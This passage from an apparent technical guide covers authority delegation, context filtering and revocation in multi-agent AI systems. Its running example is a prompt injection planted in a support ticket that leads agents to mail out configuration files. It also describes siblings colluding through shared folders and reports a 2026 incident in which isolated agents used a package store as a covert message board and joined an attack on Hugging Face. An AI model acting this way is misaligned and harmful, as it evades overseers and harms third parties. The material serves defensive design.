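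However, AAuth replaces a mechanical test with a judgment. Suppose the team's mission is to fix bugs and mail a summary, and Reader asks to mail configuration files. Under attenuation, the request fails because Reader lacks mail:send. Under AAuth, a person server has to determine that mailing those files is not part of mailing a summary, and the reason it is given may come from the misled agent. Hardt allows another AI agent to make this judgment, but that agent could be misled too. In the personal blog post *aauth now has a mission layer*, McGuinness objects that a mission's scope still rests mainly on descriptive text, which other systems cannot enforce as a shared model of authority.

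The two sides are partly describing different events. A payment processor is a separate business with its own rules, and the booking service needs new authority from the user to deal with it. Summariser only does part of Reader's job, so it should need no permissions that Reader lacks. A builder can use attenuation for spawning a child and fresh authorization for calling an outside service, as long as the person server's approval can never give a child permissions above its ceiling.

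### When the parent chooses badly

Attenuation prevents a parent from granting more than it holds, but does not limit the grant to what the task requires. In PEDIGREE, the parent chooses a subset of its own scopes, and the full set counts as a subset. A Reader that follows instructions in an attacker's paragraph can therefore give a child all of its scopes and still pass every subset test. The role's ceiling is then the main protection, so the parent must not be able to set or change it.

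One solution is for people to set the limits before the job begins. In Trujillo's design, the template's owner and a policy authority both sign the child's maximum scopes. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) extends the idea to the whole application. The application's specification describes the agents, the tools, the steps that need a person's approval and how the arrangement may change. Software outside the agents enforces those limits, and a prototype demonstrates some of the mechanisms.

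People cannot write a separate role for every task, though. The team's four scopes form 15 non-empty sets, and 20 scopes would form more than a million. A team will therefore define a few broad roles, which will sometimes allow more than a task needs. If the parent chooses the role, a misled parent will choose the broadest one available, so each agent should have a short list of roles it may use.

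Within a role, the parent can still usefully adjust the child's permissions, as long as it can only remove them. An honest Reader would narrow the child's permissions further, while a misled one would leave them at the ceiling. The damage from a bad choice is then limited to what the child can do with permissions that the ceiling allows but the task didn't require.

Limits on a tool's inputs can shrink that gap. The scope tickets:read may give access to every ticket the company has received. When starting the job, the team could use a constraint like Mandato's to restrict R to this week's ticket numbers, and every descendant would inherit that restriction. Reader could choose which of those tickets Summariser sees, but could not open last year's.

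A misled parent can also grant too little. Suppose R spawns a child to check Fixer's repairs but withholds repo:read. The child cannot see the code, and it may report that it found no faults. It passes every attenuation rule because it has less authority than its parent. The team should therefore set minimum as well as maximum permissions for children that check or monitor other agents, and the registry should refuse any request that falls below the minimum.

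## Controlling the context a child inherits and the results it returns

Scopes limit a child's actions, but the actions it attempts depend mostly on the text in its context. The rules for deriving permissions do not cover that text. Suppose Reader opens the planted ticket and then spawns Summariser with only tickets:read. If Summariser starts with a copy of Reader's conversation, it also receives the attacker's paragraph, and its summary may pass the request up to R.

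### Full copy, excerpts or a fresh start

A full copy of the parent's context suits work that depends on a long discussion, because any briefing would leave something out. OpenClaw starts children without the parent's context by default, partly because this uses fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and providers charge for. But Anthropic says a copy costs less than a fresh child when the task needs the same background.

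Both claims can be true. In Claude Code, a fork's first request reuses the parent's prompt cache, a store of text the provider has already processed, while a fresh child may need several calls to rediscover what the parent knew. But the copied text still takes up space in the child's context window. If Reader's conversation is 60,000 tokens long, five forks start with a total of 300,000 tokens of copied text, compared with 2,500 tokens for five 500-token briefings.

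A fork in Claude Code also receives exactly the parent's tools, including some that the runtime withholds from other children. From release 2.1.302, the model can start forks on its own by default. A team that wants children to inherit less can add a settings rule that denies forks without affecting other spawns.

In the model of Cai and colleagues, the parent chooses which excerpts to pass on. An honest Reader would pass on the complaint about the login page and drop the rest of the ticket, but a misled one could select the attacker's paragraph. Even an honest parent can leave out something important. If the team told the parent at the start not to touch the payments code, and the excerpts for Fixer omit that message, Fixer may edit the code without knowing the team had forbidden it.

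A child that starts fresh gets its task from text the parent wrote, so a misled parent can restate the attacker's request in that task. Summariser would also read the paragraph even if Reader didn't pass it on, because its job is to open tickets. A fresh start therefore helps most when the child doesn't need to read the outside material. Fixer doesn't need to, as long as its briefing describes the fault without quoting the ticket.

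Most fresh children in Claude Code also receive the project instruction files. The built-in research agents, Explore and Plan, skip them, and the omitClaudeMd setting keeps most of these files from a custom child. Instruction files in a subfolder can still load when the child works on files there.

### Filtering memory by label

Role-scoped memory projection, which Cai and colleagues propose, takes the choice of excerpts away from the parent's model. The runtime divides the parent's memory into segments and gives each a sensitivity label. Their example has three levels, from lowest to highest: public, task-local and privileged. Each role has a clearance, and a child receives only the segments at or below it:

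m(b) = { s in m(a) : ℓ(s) ≤ c(ρ(b)) }

Here m(a) is the parent's memory, ℓ(s) is the label of segment s, and c(ρ(b)) is the clearance of the child's role.

Suppose Reader has quoted the planted ticket in its report to R, and R now spawns Fixer with task-local clearance.

| Segment in R's memory | Label | Copied to Fixer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team's coding rules | public | Yes |
| Reader's report, with the attacker's paragraph | task-local | Yes |
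| Addresses for the weekly summary | privileged | No |

The filter keeps the addresses from a child that doesn't need them. It lets the attacker's paragraph through because that paragraph is in the same segment as the bug description, which Fixer needs. Labelling the whole report privileged would block both the attacker's paragraph and the bug description.

The difficulty is that these labels measure how secret a text is, and the attacker's paragraph is not secret. It is dangerous because an outsider wrote it. A builder can add a second label for trust and apply it in the opposite direction, so that a segment passes only if

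ℓ(s) ≤ c(ρ(b)) and t(s) ≥ f(ρ(b))

where t(s) is the trust level of the segment's source and f(ρ(b)) is the lowest level the role accepts. Summariser can do little harm, so its role could accept text from outside. Fixer can change code, so its role would accept only text from the team. Reader's report would then not reach Fixer at all, and the bug description would have to travel in a form that gives an outsider no room to write sentences.

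The labels also have to specify which agent's task a segment belongs to. Cai and colleagues argue that projection would have blocked the keyword rule in their inheritance experiment, because the rule was local to the main agent's task. But under the plain three-level order, a child with task-local clearance would have received the rule.

This control works only if the runtime attaches the right label when it stores the text. Text that arrives through a tool is easy to label, since whatever the ticket system returns came from outside. Text that a model writes is much harder to label, because once Reader has opened the ticket, any sentence it writes afterward may contain the attacker's request in new words.

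The safe rule gives each new text the lowest trust level of anything in the writer's context, so Reader's output becomes untrusted after the first ticket and stays that way. If the runtime instead lets the model label its own notes, the attacker's paragraph can include an instruction to label them trusted. Until somebody finds a reliable way to label text that models write, it is more dependable to decide before the job starts which agents read outside text and which can do damage, and to keep the two groups separate.

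### Withdrawing something a child has already inherited

A filter at the moment of the spawn cannot help if the team discovers the attacker's paragraph later. For this case, Cai and colleagues propose a revision log that the parent and all its children can read. The log is append-only, meaning that software can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones. Each entry records an operation (update or revoke), the segment it concerns and the time. An item c that child b inherited at time t₀ remains valid under this condition:

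valid(c, b, t₀) ⇔ the log has no entry (revoke, seg(c), t) with t > t₀

where seg(c) is the segment that contains c.

Suppose R spawns Fixer at 10:00 and passes it Reader's report as segment 17. At 10:05 a team member notices the attacker's paragraph, and the runtime adds the entry (revoke, 17, 10:05). At 10:06 Fixer is about to save a code change. The check finds the entry, so Fixer should not act on the report.

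The published condition covers only revocations, which is too narrow for one of the paper's own examples. In that example, a child overwrites a file that its parent has verified, and the proposed fix relies on an update entry. A builder should have the check respond to both revocations and update entries.

The check is weaker if the child's model is responsible for consulting the log, because a model under the attacker's influence may skip the check or ignore the result. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a stronger version in which the runtime checks the log whenever an agent tries to write or commit something, and rejects or delays any action based on an outdated item.

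That version requires the runtime to know which items an action is based on. The runtime can compare revision numbers for a file, but it has no such record for text in a model's context, because every part of the context can influence every word of the output. Cai and colleagues say a revoked instruction becomes "inert", which is too strong. By 10:05 Fixer may have copied the instruction into its own notes, which belong to a different segment that has not been revoked. The cautious response is to use the log to identify every child that received segment 17, stop those children, and start replacements from clean material.

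Somebody has to notice a problem before revoking an entry, and revocation cannot undo what the child has already done. Write access to the log also needs protection. In the paper's design, the parent controls the log, so a compromised parent could leave the attacker's text in force or revoke a genuine correction from the user. The log as described does not distinguish a legitimate user's commands from an attacker's. A builder should record who made each entry and let only the user or the runtime revoke something the user said.

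### Secrets that bypass the scopes

A child can also acquire authority that appears in no certificate. Environment variables, the named values that a program normally passes to every program it starts, are a common source because developers often store passwords and keys in them. Suppose the team starts R's runtime with the mail server's password in such a variable. Fixer has no mail:send scope, but it has a command line for running tests. If the command line inherits the variable and can reach the network, Fixer can log in to the mail server directly, without any component checking a scope.

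The runtime should start each child's commands with an empty environment and add only the variables on a short list. Giving the child a new session may not clear its environment. OpenClaw's children, for example, have separate sessions but share the resources of one gateway process, so an owner should check what a child's commands can read.

Files cause similar leaks. OpenClaw's tool for reading another session's history blanks out text that looks like a credential. The raw transcript on disk is not redacted, and the parent receives a notice containing its path when the child finishes. Claude Code keeps children's transcripts in the user's home folder for 30 days by default. Any agent whose file tools reach those folders can read secrets that a filtered view would have hidden.

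A memory directory can carry an attacker's text from one job to the next. When an owner gives a Claude Code child persistent memory, the runtime loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the child's notes, whichever comes first, into each new instance. A compromised Summariser could write the attacker's paragraph into those notes, and next week's Summariser would start with it despite copying nothing from its parent. Turning on memory also gives the child tools for writing and editing files, which an owner may not expect if the child was meant only to read.

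Access leaked through an open session is the hardest kind to see in a configuration file. An agent that controls a browser logged in to the company's mail can access that mail. In Claude Code, a child doesn't have to share its parent's connection to an external tool server. If the child's definition contains the server's full configuration, the runtime opens a connection for that child and closes it when the child finishes. This reduces the child's access only if the new connection uses a login with fewer permissions.

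### When a parent acts on a child's report

A child's report enters the context of a parent that usually has more authority. If Summariser's report contains an instruction to send the configuration files to an outside address and R follows it, the mail service has no basis for rejecting the request, because R is using its own valid certificate and its own mail:send scope.

Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. The folder also held the billing records. A user without access to the folder told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler did so, destroying the records. The compiler was a deputy for two parties, and it used the authority one had given it to carry out the other's request.

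Agents may be especially easy to confuse in this way. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci et al., 2025), cited by Cai and colleagues, reported 100% compliance with malicious requests from other agents, even among models that resisted the same injection when it reached them directly.

Hardy's remedy was the capability. If the user had passed the compiler a reference to the output file, and the compiler had used only that reference, it could not have written to the billing file. For agents, the equivalent rule is that a parent acting on a child's request may use only the scopes the child holds. R would then refuse to send mail at Reader's request, because Reader lacks mail:send.

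Applied strictly, this rule would also block the weekly summary that R has to mail, because it draws on Reader's report. The team can avoid this by fixing the recipients before any agent opens a ticket. The report can then affect the message's content but not its recipients. A misled Reader could still put the configuration files into the summary, but they would reach only the team.

#### Checking the report before the parent reads it

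Claude Code scans a child's final report before the parent's model reads it. According to Anthropic, the scan inserts a backslash into text that imitates the runtime's messages or the start of a speaker's turn, so the parent reads it as ordinary text. It adds a warning line to reports that imitate such messages or mention certain permission settings. Reports returned directly as a child's result also arrive under a header stating that any instructions or approvals inside are the child's words and do not carry the user's authority.

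The scan matches text against patterns and removes nothing. It doesn't assess whether a request is malicious, so a polite sentence asking R to send some files to a contractor would probably match none of the patterns. The header applies to that sentence, but it is also just text, and the model may not follow it. The session's permission checks are a firmer protection, because any tool call the report leads to still has to pass them.

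OpenClaw takes a child's status (success, error, timeout or unknown) from the runtime rather than from the child's text, so a child that timed out cannot claim that it finished. A status of "success" does not show that the work is correct. The result itself is the child's latest message or, if there is none, a cleaned-up version of the latest tool output. In the second case, text from a planted ticket could reach the parent without passing through the child's model. OpenClaw also instructs the parent to rewrite results in its own voice before they go to the user, which can remove any sign that a sentence came from outside.

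#### Structured results

Having the child fill in a form is more effective. For each ticket, Reader could return the ticket number, one of eight fault categories and one of four severity levels. The runtime would reject any report with other values or extra fields. Apart from the ticket number, which the runtime already knows, there are 8 × 4 = 32 possible answers per ticket, or 5 bits, which is too little to hold a sentence about configuration files.

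Adding a free-text "notes" field would undo most of this. A file path field could do the same unless the runtime checks the path against the list of existing files, because an attacker could write an instruction as a path. Even a valid form can contain false information, since the planted ticket could lead Reader to mark a serious security fault as minor or send Fixer to the wrong file.

Forms also lose detail. A complaint that fits none of the eight categories ends up in the nearest one, and the weekly summary needs full sentences. When the text itself is needed, the runtime can store Summariser's paragraphs and give R only their reference numbers. R decides which paragraphs to include, and ordinary software inserts them into the message. R, which can send mail, therefore never sees the attacker's request, although the people who read the mail may.

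*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes this separation further with CaMeL, a system whose custom interpreter controls which data may flow into which actions. Cai and colleagues report that CaMeL achieved provable security on 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents that face prompt injection. This protection is much stronger than a warning header, but it did not extend to the remaining third of the tasks.

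### Siblings that combine their permissions

Suppose the team moves mail:send from R to a new child, Mailer, which can read neither tickets nor code. Reader can read the configuration files but cannot send them, and Mailer can send mail but has nothing secret to put in it. Each child passes every comparison with its parent's delegable scopes and its role's ceiling. If both can write to one folder, however, Reader can leave the files there with a note, and Mailer can pick them up and send them. For two compromised children with a shared channel, the effective permissions are the union of their scopes:

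S(Reader) ∪ S(Mailer) = {repo:read, tickets:read, mail:send}

A builder should therefore check groups of child agents as well as each agent. Ten siblings form 45 pairs, but if all ten share a folder, one check of their combined scopes covers the worst case. The combined scopes should not include all three of access to secrets, exposure to outside text and a way to send data out. If they do, the builder has to remove a scope or close the channel the siblings share.

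Some channels between agents are official features. When a Claude Code child has the messaging tool, the runtime gives it a list of any other named agents in the session that it can message. If a child wakes a finished agent in an interactive session, that agent normally reports to the child instead of to the main conversation. OpenClaw doesn't give children its messaging tools by default, so they can't message other agents directly, but they can still communicate through shared files.

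Claude Code can give a child its own copy of the code repository in a separate working folder, and it checks that the child's commands stay inside that copy. However, if the agent team feature is on and the main conversation spawns a named child in an interactive session, the child may start as a "teammate" in the main session's folder, even if its definition asks for a separate copy. To prevent this, the spawn call itself has to request isolation.

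In a July 2026 incident, agents communicated without an official channel. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had launched for a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep isolated. The agents used a shared store for software packages as a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. OpenAI had launched these agents itself, so a check on spawns would not have controlled communication between them. Spawning may have played a part earlier, since Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that a model in training that May had created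 several agents, which left notes for one another.

The agents could post to the message board using only the permissions needed to install packages. Auditors looking for shared channels should therefore include services that agents are supposed to only read from, because agents can write to one another through a service that stores or displays their requests. Giving each child its own package cache removes that channel but requires more storage and repeated downloads.

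If siblings need to exchange information, the runtime can pass it between them in the same kind of form that Reader uses for its reports. This slows leaks but doesn't stop them. Two compromised siblings that agreed on a code could pass 5 bits per ticket. Over 200 tickets, that would be 1,000 bits, or 125 characters at 8 bits each, which is more than enough for a password but too little for a code repository.

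## Checking the chain at each action and revoking a whole branch

The registry checks Summariser once, when Reader spawns it. Summariser may then call the ticket system hundreds of times, and the team may revoke Reader between two of those calls. The ticket system therefore has to check the whole delegation chain, from Summariser back to R, at each request.

Suppose R spawns Reader 120 seconds into the job with a 900-second credential, which expires at 1,020 seconds. Reader spawns Summariser at 200 seconds. Summariser also requests a 900-second credential, but the registry ends it when Reader's expires.

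| Agent | Parent named in the credential | Scopes | Expires at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | none | repo:read, repo:write, tickets:read, mail:send | 3,600 s |
| Reader | R | repo:read, tickets:read | 1,020 s |
| Summariser | Reader | tickets:read | 1,020 s |

At 250 seconds Summariser asks for a ticket, and the ticket system makes six checks.

1. Key: Summariser's runtime signs a fresh random number, which shows that it holds the key in the credential.
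2. Signatures: all three credentials verify, under a key that the ticket system already trusts.
3. Links: Summariser's credential names Reader, Reader's names R, and R's names no parent.
4. Narrowing: each agent's scopes are a subset of its parent's, and Summariser's include tickets:read.
5. Expiry: all three credentials are still in date.
6. Revocation: the team has withdrawn none of the three.

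Trujillo also requires a resource to refuse a chain in which a certificate names a parent missing from the chain, or in which two certificates contain the same spawn nonce. If the resource finds two unrevoked certificates for one identity, it must refuse both.

Most of these checks repeat those the registry made at the spawn. The revocation check is essential at each call because it can catch a withdrawal that came after the spawn. If parents sign for their children, the narrowing check is also essential, because an independent party may not have made it before.

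### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that checks authority at every tool call and has been tested against attacks. A wrapper around the agent's tools sends each proposed call to a policy engine. If the engine approves the call, it issues a signed token for one action on one resource. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the token before forwarding the call. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

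The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold. The agent must not be in the sandbox, and its trust score must be high enough. The tool must be in the catalogue, and the policy must allow the agent's declared purpose. The session must already hold any permissions the call depends on, and the new token must not complete a forbidden combination. Sensitive inputs must come from an acceptable source. If R tried to send mail to an address that appeared only in a customer's ticket, this last condition would block the call, even though R holds mail:send.

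An agent can delegate its token to a child in the same session. For a parent token with action a, resource r, call budget b, expiry e and remaining depth d, the child's token must satisfy

a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

If R's token for reading tickets has a remaining depth of 2, Reader's token can have a depth of at most 1 and Summariser's 0, so Summariser cannot delegate further. The action and resource stay fixed, so R cannot narrow a token for all tickets to cover only this week's. The published rule compares each child's budget only with its parent's, so call budgets could multiply, as copied spending caps do, unless the gateway deducts what a parent has passed on.

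The gateway verifies a delegated token from the child back to the root. At each step it checks the signature, that the token's permissions don't exceed its parent's, and whether anyone has revoked the token. At the end it checks the root token against the policy engine's key. It never reuses an earlier result. If the team revokes Reader's token, Summariser's next call fails without anyone having to find Summariser's token.

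The narrowing check uses a snapshot of the parent's limits taken at delegation. To reduce Reader's authority later, the team must revoke the token and issue a new one, because Summariser's token would still match the old snapshot.

#### The attack tests

Suresh and Gao ran AgentCap on two public test suites for prompt injection. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, set in banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, and the researchers added 51 clean ones. They ran each suite with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, with and without AgentCap, and kept the tasks, attacks and model settings the same.

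| Suite and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with | Drop in clean tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% | 5.9 points |

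Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to make the model write certain text, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used an input that the policy did not protect, or a value from a field that the policy had not labelled as untrusted.

The reduction in attacks is large, but it depends on good policies. The researchers wrote a policy for each AgentDojo domain from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, then froze it before the runs. They therefore knew every legitimate task in advance, which a team deploying agents usually doesn't. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 74.88% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 59.64% for Progent, an earlier system in which the model writes the policies during the run. Some of that gap may come from who wrote the policies. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the paper doesn't show how much the results vary.

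There is much less evidence on delegation, because neither suite tests a tree of agents. The researchers built separate scenarios in which agents tried nine times to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session, and AgentCap rejected all nine attempts. This confirms that the rules work on the cases their designers thought of, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker could do with a tree of 31 agents.

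The checks are fast. Verifying a three-level chain took a median of 151.4 microseconds over 10,000 repetitions, so checking 200 calls by Summariser would add about 30 milliseconds. A gateway that had to query a remote service about revocation would take much longer.

AgentCap also assumes that agents can reach tools only through the gateway, so a mail password left in an environment variable would defeat it. Suresh and Gao leave it to future work to track where information came from once an agent has summarised it, so an attacker's address that Reader had rewritten into its report might reach R without the "untrusted" label.

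### What OAuth token exchange requires

Many companies already control access to their services with OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens. An extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets a program trade one token for another. It is an approved internet standard, unlike the individual drafts on agents.

The program sends a subject token, which represents the party it is acting for. It can also send an actor token, which represents the party that will act. The authorization server may then issue a combined token with an "act" field that names the actor. If the actor passes the work on, the next token can nest one act field inside another. A token for Summariser could name the team as the subject and Summariser as the current actor, with Reader and R in the nested act fields.

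The ticket system cannot use these nested actors to check the delegation chain, because under the standard earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions." It can consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, so it could not refuse Summariser just because Reader, one level in, has lost its authority. The nested fields also prove little by themselves, since one server signs the whole token and the earlier actors sign nothing.

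Trujillo's draft says that under the RFC 8693 standard "downstream tokens MUST be a subset of upstream grants", and adopts that principle for agents. The standard has no such requirement. It mentions that a new token might be narrower and suggests using scopes to limit abuse, but it leaves the rules to each server.

The standard allows a new token to keep all of the old token's scopes and to outlive it. In one of its two examples, a token with the scopes "orders profile history" produces a token with the same three scopes that expires 3,010 seconds after the first one does. In the other, the new token outlives the old one by 3,550 seconds. The standard also does not require a server to revoke the new token when it revokes the old one.

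This mistake does not affect Trujillo's design, which has its own subset rule. But a builder who relies on his description could wrongly assume that any OAuth server will narrow a child's scopes. The builder has to configure the server to compare scopes, cap the child's expiry and pass on revocations, and then test that it does.

A token can contain an optional "may_act" field that names who may act for its subject, and the server can refuse to exchange the token for anyone else. R's token could name Reader in advance, but not a child that has no identifier yet. The server should also make each program prove its identity, because otherwise anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

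*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and validate the path across exchanges. The June 2026 version, which is still a draft, includes options to disclose the full path, part of it or only the actor. These options would matter to a company that wants to hide its internal agents from an outside service.

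### A ceiling set by the owner of the data

In all of these designs, the side that runs the agents decides how far authority may be delegated. The owner of the data may also want to be involved in that decision. For example, a supplier that owns the ticket system may let R read it but object to R's grandchildren doing so.

In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) of the Korea Trade Network propose a way to give the owner that say. They write about dataspaces, in which companies share data under negotiated agreements that software enforces. In their design, the agreement limits which fields any child agent may read, which actions it may take, for what purpose, and how many hops it may be from the first agent. The agents' operator can delegate as it likes within those limits.

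The example is a certificate of origin, a trade document with three classes of field. Basic facts such as the product code are public, quantities and values are commercial, and company names are the most sensitive. The owner lets children read only the public fields, only for customs clearance, and only at depth 1. A child can therefore check the product code, but a request to look up the risk of a named buyer fails because the buyer's name is above the sensitivity ceiling.

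The child presents its own key, the agreement's identifier, a timestamp and a chain of signatures leading back to a key issued to the first agent. The verifier counts the signatures to find the child's depth, then works out the child's rights from the agreement as it stands at that moment, rather than from a token that lists them. Summariser's chain would have two signatures below R, one by R for Reader and one by Reader for Summariser, so its depth would be 2 and a supplier with a depth limit of 1 would refuse Summariser.

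Counting the hops in the chain is safer than trusting a depth field that an agent fills in. But a parent could still hide a hop by sharing its secret key with a child, because the two would then look like one agent. The count is therefore reliable only if the runtime keeps the keys away from agents, as described earlier.

Lee and Lee say they have not evaluated this part of their design. They also point out that a parent with legitimate access to a sensitive field can paste it into the child's task. The ceiling does not prevent this, because it limits only what the child can get from the owner.

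Limits on fields can also miss protected values in free text. A related experiment tested a filter that removes protected fields from a tool's response before the model receives it. Protected values reached the model in all 105 cases without the filter and in none with it. But when the same kind of value was in free text or similar places, the filter missed it in all seven cases the researchers could score. A customer's ticket is mostly free text, so a supplier could hide the "customer name" field and still reveal the name in the complaint.

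### Revoking credentials and killing processes

Suppose the team discovers the planted ticket at 300 seconds and wants to stop Reader and every agent below it. The team can revoke their credentials, kill their processes, or both.

Revocation stops the agents at any resource that checks for it. A revoked agent can still run up charges for model calls, edit local files and use a connection that a resource checked only when it opened. Killing the agent's process stops all of that, but a copy of its bearer token may still work elsewhere. The team needs to do both, and the order matters because if the runtime kills Summariser while Reader is still active, Reader can spawn it again.

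A safe sequence starts at the top of the branch.

1. The registry marks Reader as revoked and refuses further spawns by Reader or any of its descendants.
2. The registry follows the parent links downward and revokes every descendant's credential.
3. The runtime kills the processes.
4. The runtime looks again for new members of the branch, in case a spawn was under way when the sequence began.

When the registry records a new child, it should check in the same indivisible operation that none of the child's ancestors is revoked. This would make the last step unnecessary. Trujillo's five checks at the spawn do not include the status of the requester's ancestors, so if the team revoked only a grandparent, a grandchild with permission to spawn could still create new agents.

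He also doesn't state in his revocation rules that revoking an agent revokes its children. A resource that validates every certificate in the chain would refuse the children anyway, but one that checks only Summariser's own certificate would keep accepting Summariser.

The draft handles a similar problem well for agents spawned across companies. One company can grant another the right to spawn agents from its template, and each resulting certificate contains the grant's identifier. When the company withdraws the grant, its registry can use that identifier to find all the certificates and must revoke them. A registry could find and revoke a whole branch in a similar way, because each child's certificate identifies its parent.

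### Children that outlive their parent

A child that is still running after its parent has ended is an orphan. This can happen without an attack, when a parent crashes or finishes while a child is working in the background. ZeroClaw and L3M's drive level avoid orphans by ending the child when its parent's call ends, but under OpenClaw's default settings an orphan could run for a long time.

An orphan holds authority from an agent that no longer exists, and it may have nobody to report to. Trujillo's limit on a child's lifetime is meant to prevent this, but it is only a recommendation. After a template is disabled, agents already running under it may keep running until their certificates expire, which can take up to seven days. A team that finds a dangerous fault in Summariser's template should therefore revoke the certificates instead of just disabling the template.

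Checking every ancestor creates the opposite problem. If Reader finishes first and the registry automatically revokes its certificate, as Trujillo requires, a resource that validates the full chain will refuse Summariser in the middle of its work. Reader should wait for its children to finish, or the registry should give Summariser a new credential that lists R as its parent. The new credential needs another scope check, because R has more scopes to pass on than Reader did.

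Crashes are harder to handle because a crashed parent cannot report that it has ended. A lease solves this by giving Summariser a credential that lasts 60 seconds, which the runtime renews only while Reader is alive. If Reader crashes, Summariser loses access within a minute, even if no one notices the crash.

### When to revoke, and what state the work is in

*Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, lists seven reasons for revoking an agent. For each reason, it defines what happens to the agent's descendants and who may authorize a fresh start. A trusted kernel enforces these rules and records whether the agent's work ended in a clean, partial or unknown state, treating unknown as partial.

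| Reason for revocation | State of the work | Descendants | Who may authorize a restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-1: breach of a fundamental prohibition | Always partial | All revoked | The human principal |
| R-2: action outside the agent's mandate | Clean if the kernel blocked it in advance, otherwise partial or unknown | All revoked | The human principal |
| R-3: no response to a control signal | Always unknown | Those that respond may continue, subject to a check of their own authority | The operator, who must notify the principal |
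| R-4: limit on irreversible actions | Clean if stopped before any such action, otherwise partial | All revoked | The human principal |
| R-5: planned rotation | Clean at a natural break, otherwise partial | Not affected | The operator |
| R-6: operator's decision | Clean at a natural break, partial if stopped after irreversible actions | The operator chooses | The operator, who must notify the principal |
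| R-7: deadlock between agents | Always unknown | Every agent in the deadlock stops together | The human principal |

The state of the work matters as much as the revocation. If Fixer has changed only two of three files when the kernel stops it, the code may be worse than before Fixer started. With a "partial" record, the team knows to inspect the repository before starting a replacement.

The exceptions in the table conflict with a resource's check of every ancestor. In a planned rotation, the kernel revokes Reader and leaves Summariser running, but Summariser's next call would fail because its chain contains a revoked credential. A builder who wants these exceptions has to issue the child a new credential before revoking the parent's.

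Under R-2, if the planted ticket leads Reader to attempt even one action outside its mandate, the kernel stops the whole branch until a person approves a restart. This contains the attack quickly, but it also lets anyone who can file a ticket halt the work.

AgentCap reacts more gradually. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every anomaly, including a refused call, multiplies the score by 0.7. Three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. Under the default settings, the agent loses its write permissions after the second and goes into a sandbox with no permissions after the third. A normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so an agent needs 79 normal results to recover from one anomaly. An attacker gets a few more attempts than under R-2, but an honest agent can recover from an occasional mistake. A team could combine the two approaches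 by revoking immediately when an agent tries to send mail or obtain new scopes, and using the score for everything else.

### How long a revoked branch can keep acting

Revocation takes effect only when the resource learns of it. Suppose the team revokes Reader at 300 seconds. If the ticket system checks only expiry dates, Summariser can continue until 1,020 seconds:

1,020 − 300 = 720 seconds

If the ticket system looks up the status of every agent in the chain and keeps each answer for 60 seconds, it may have received a "valid" answer for Reader just before 300. It then accepts Summariser until just before 360. In general, for a credential that expires at time E, a revocation at time t and a cache that keeps answers for C seconds, the longest delay is

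min(E − t, C)

| What the ticket system checks | Latest time Summariser can act | Delay after revocation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry only, if the registry had not capped Summariser's 900 seconds | 1,100 s | 800 s |
| Expiry only, with the cap | 1,020 s | 720 s |
| Status of Summariser alone, if the team revoked only Reader | 1,020 s | 720 s |
| Status of the whole chain, cached for 60 seconds | 360 s | 60 s |
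| Status of the whole chain, cached for 5 seconds | 305 s | 5 s |

At one call per second, the second row allows 720 calls and the fourth allows 60. Delays at different points add up. If the status service updates its list every 300 seconds and the ticket system has a 60-second cache, Summariser could stay active for 360 seconds.

Lee and Lee measured this trade-off on a test installation of the software that many dataspaces use. They revoked an agreement between two companies rather than an agent's credential, but the mechanism is similar. With a live lookup for each action, the first refusal came 34 milliseconds after revocation. With a five-second cache, the first refusal came after 5,025 milliseconds, and the software had approved 99 more actions by then. With a thirty-second cache, it approved 591 actions after revocation.

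They also tested a version that looked up the agreement for each action but did not check the separate register of revocations. It approved all 439 actions in the thirty seconds they observed, because the agreement was still on file and only the register showed that it was no longer in force. An auditor should therefore revoke a test agent and check that its actions are refused, since software that looks up a record at every call may still be checking the wrong one.

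The live lookup added 20.4 milliseconds to each call, or about one second over a plan of 50 steps. For Summariser's 200 tickets, it would add about four seconds. That is little compared with the time a model spends on the tickets, so the team could manage without a cache. A busier service could use a cached status for reads and look it up live before changing code or sending mail.

Sato requires a live check of this kind before an irreversible action. In his design, the kernel withdraws the whole branch's authority in one step, but the signal that stops each process may take up to 30 seconds in a single-region cluster, or longer if the operator declares a higher limit. The live check prevents an agent deep in the tree from taking an irreversible action during that delay.

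### When the status service is down

Under Trujillo's rules, a resource rejects any certificate whose status it cannot look up, so a failed status service also stops agents already running. He notes that implementers under operational pressure relax this rule more often than any other.
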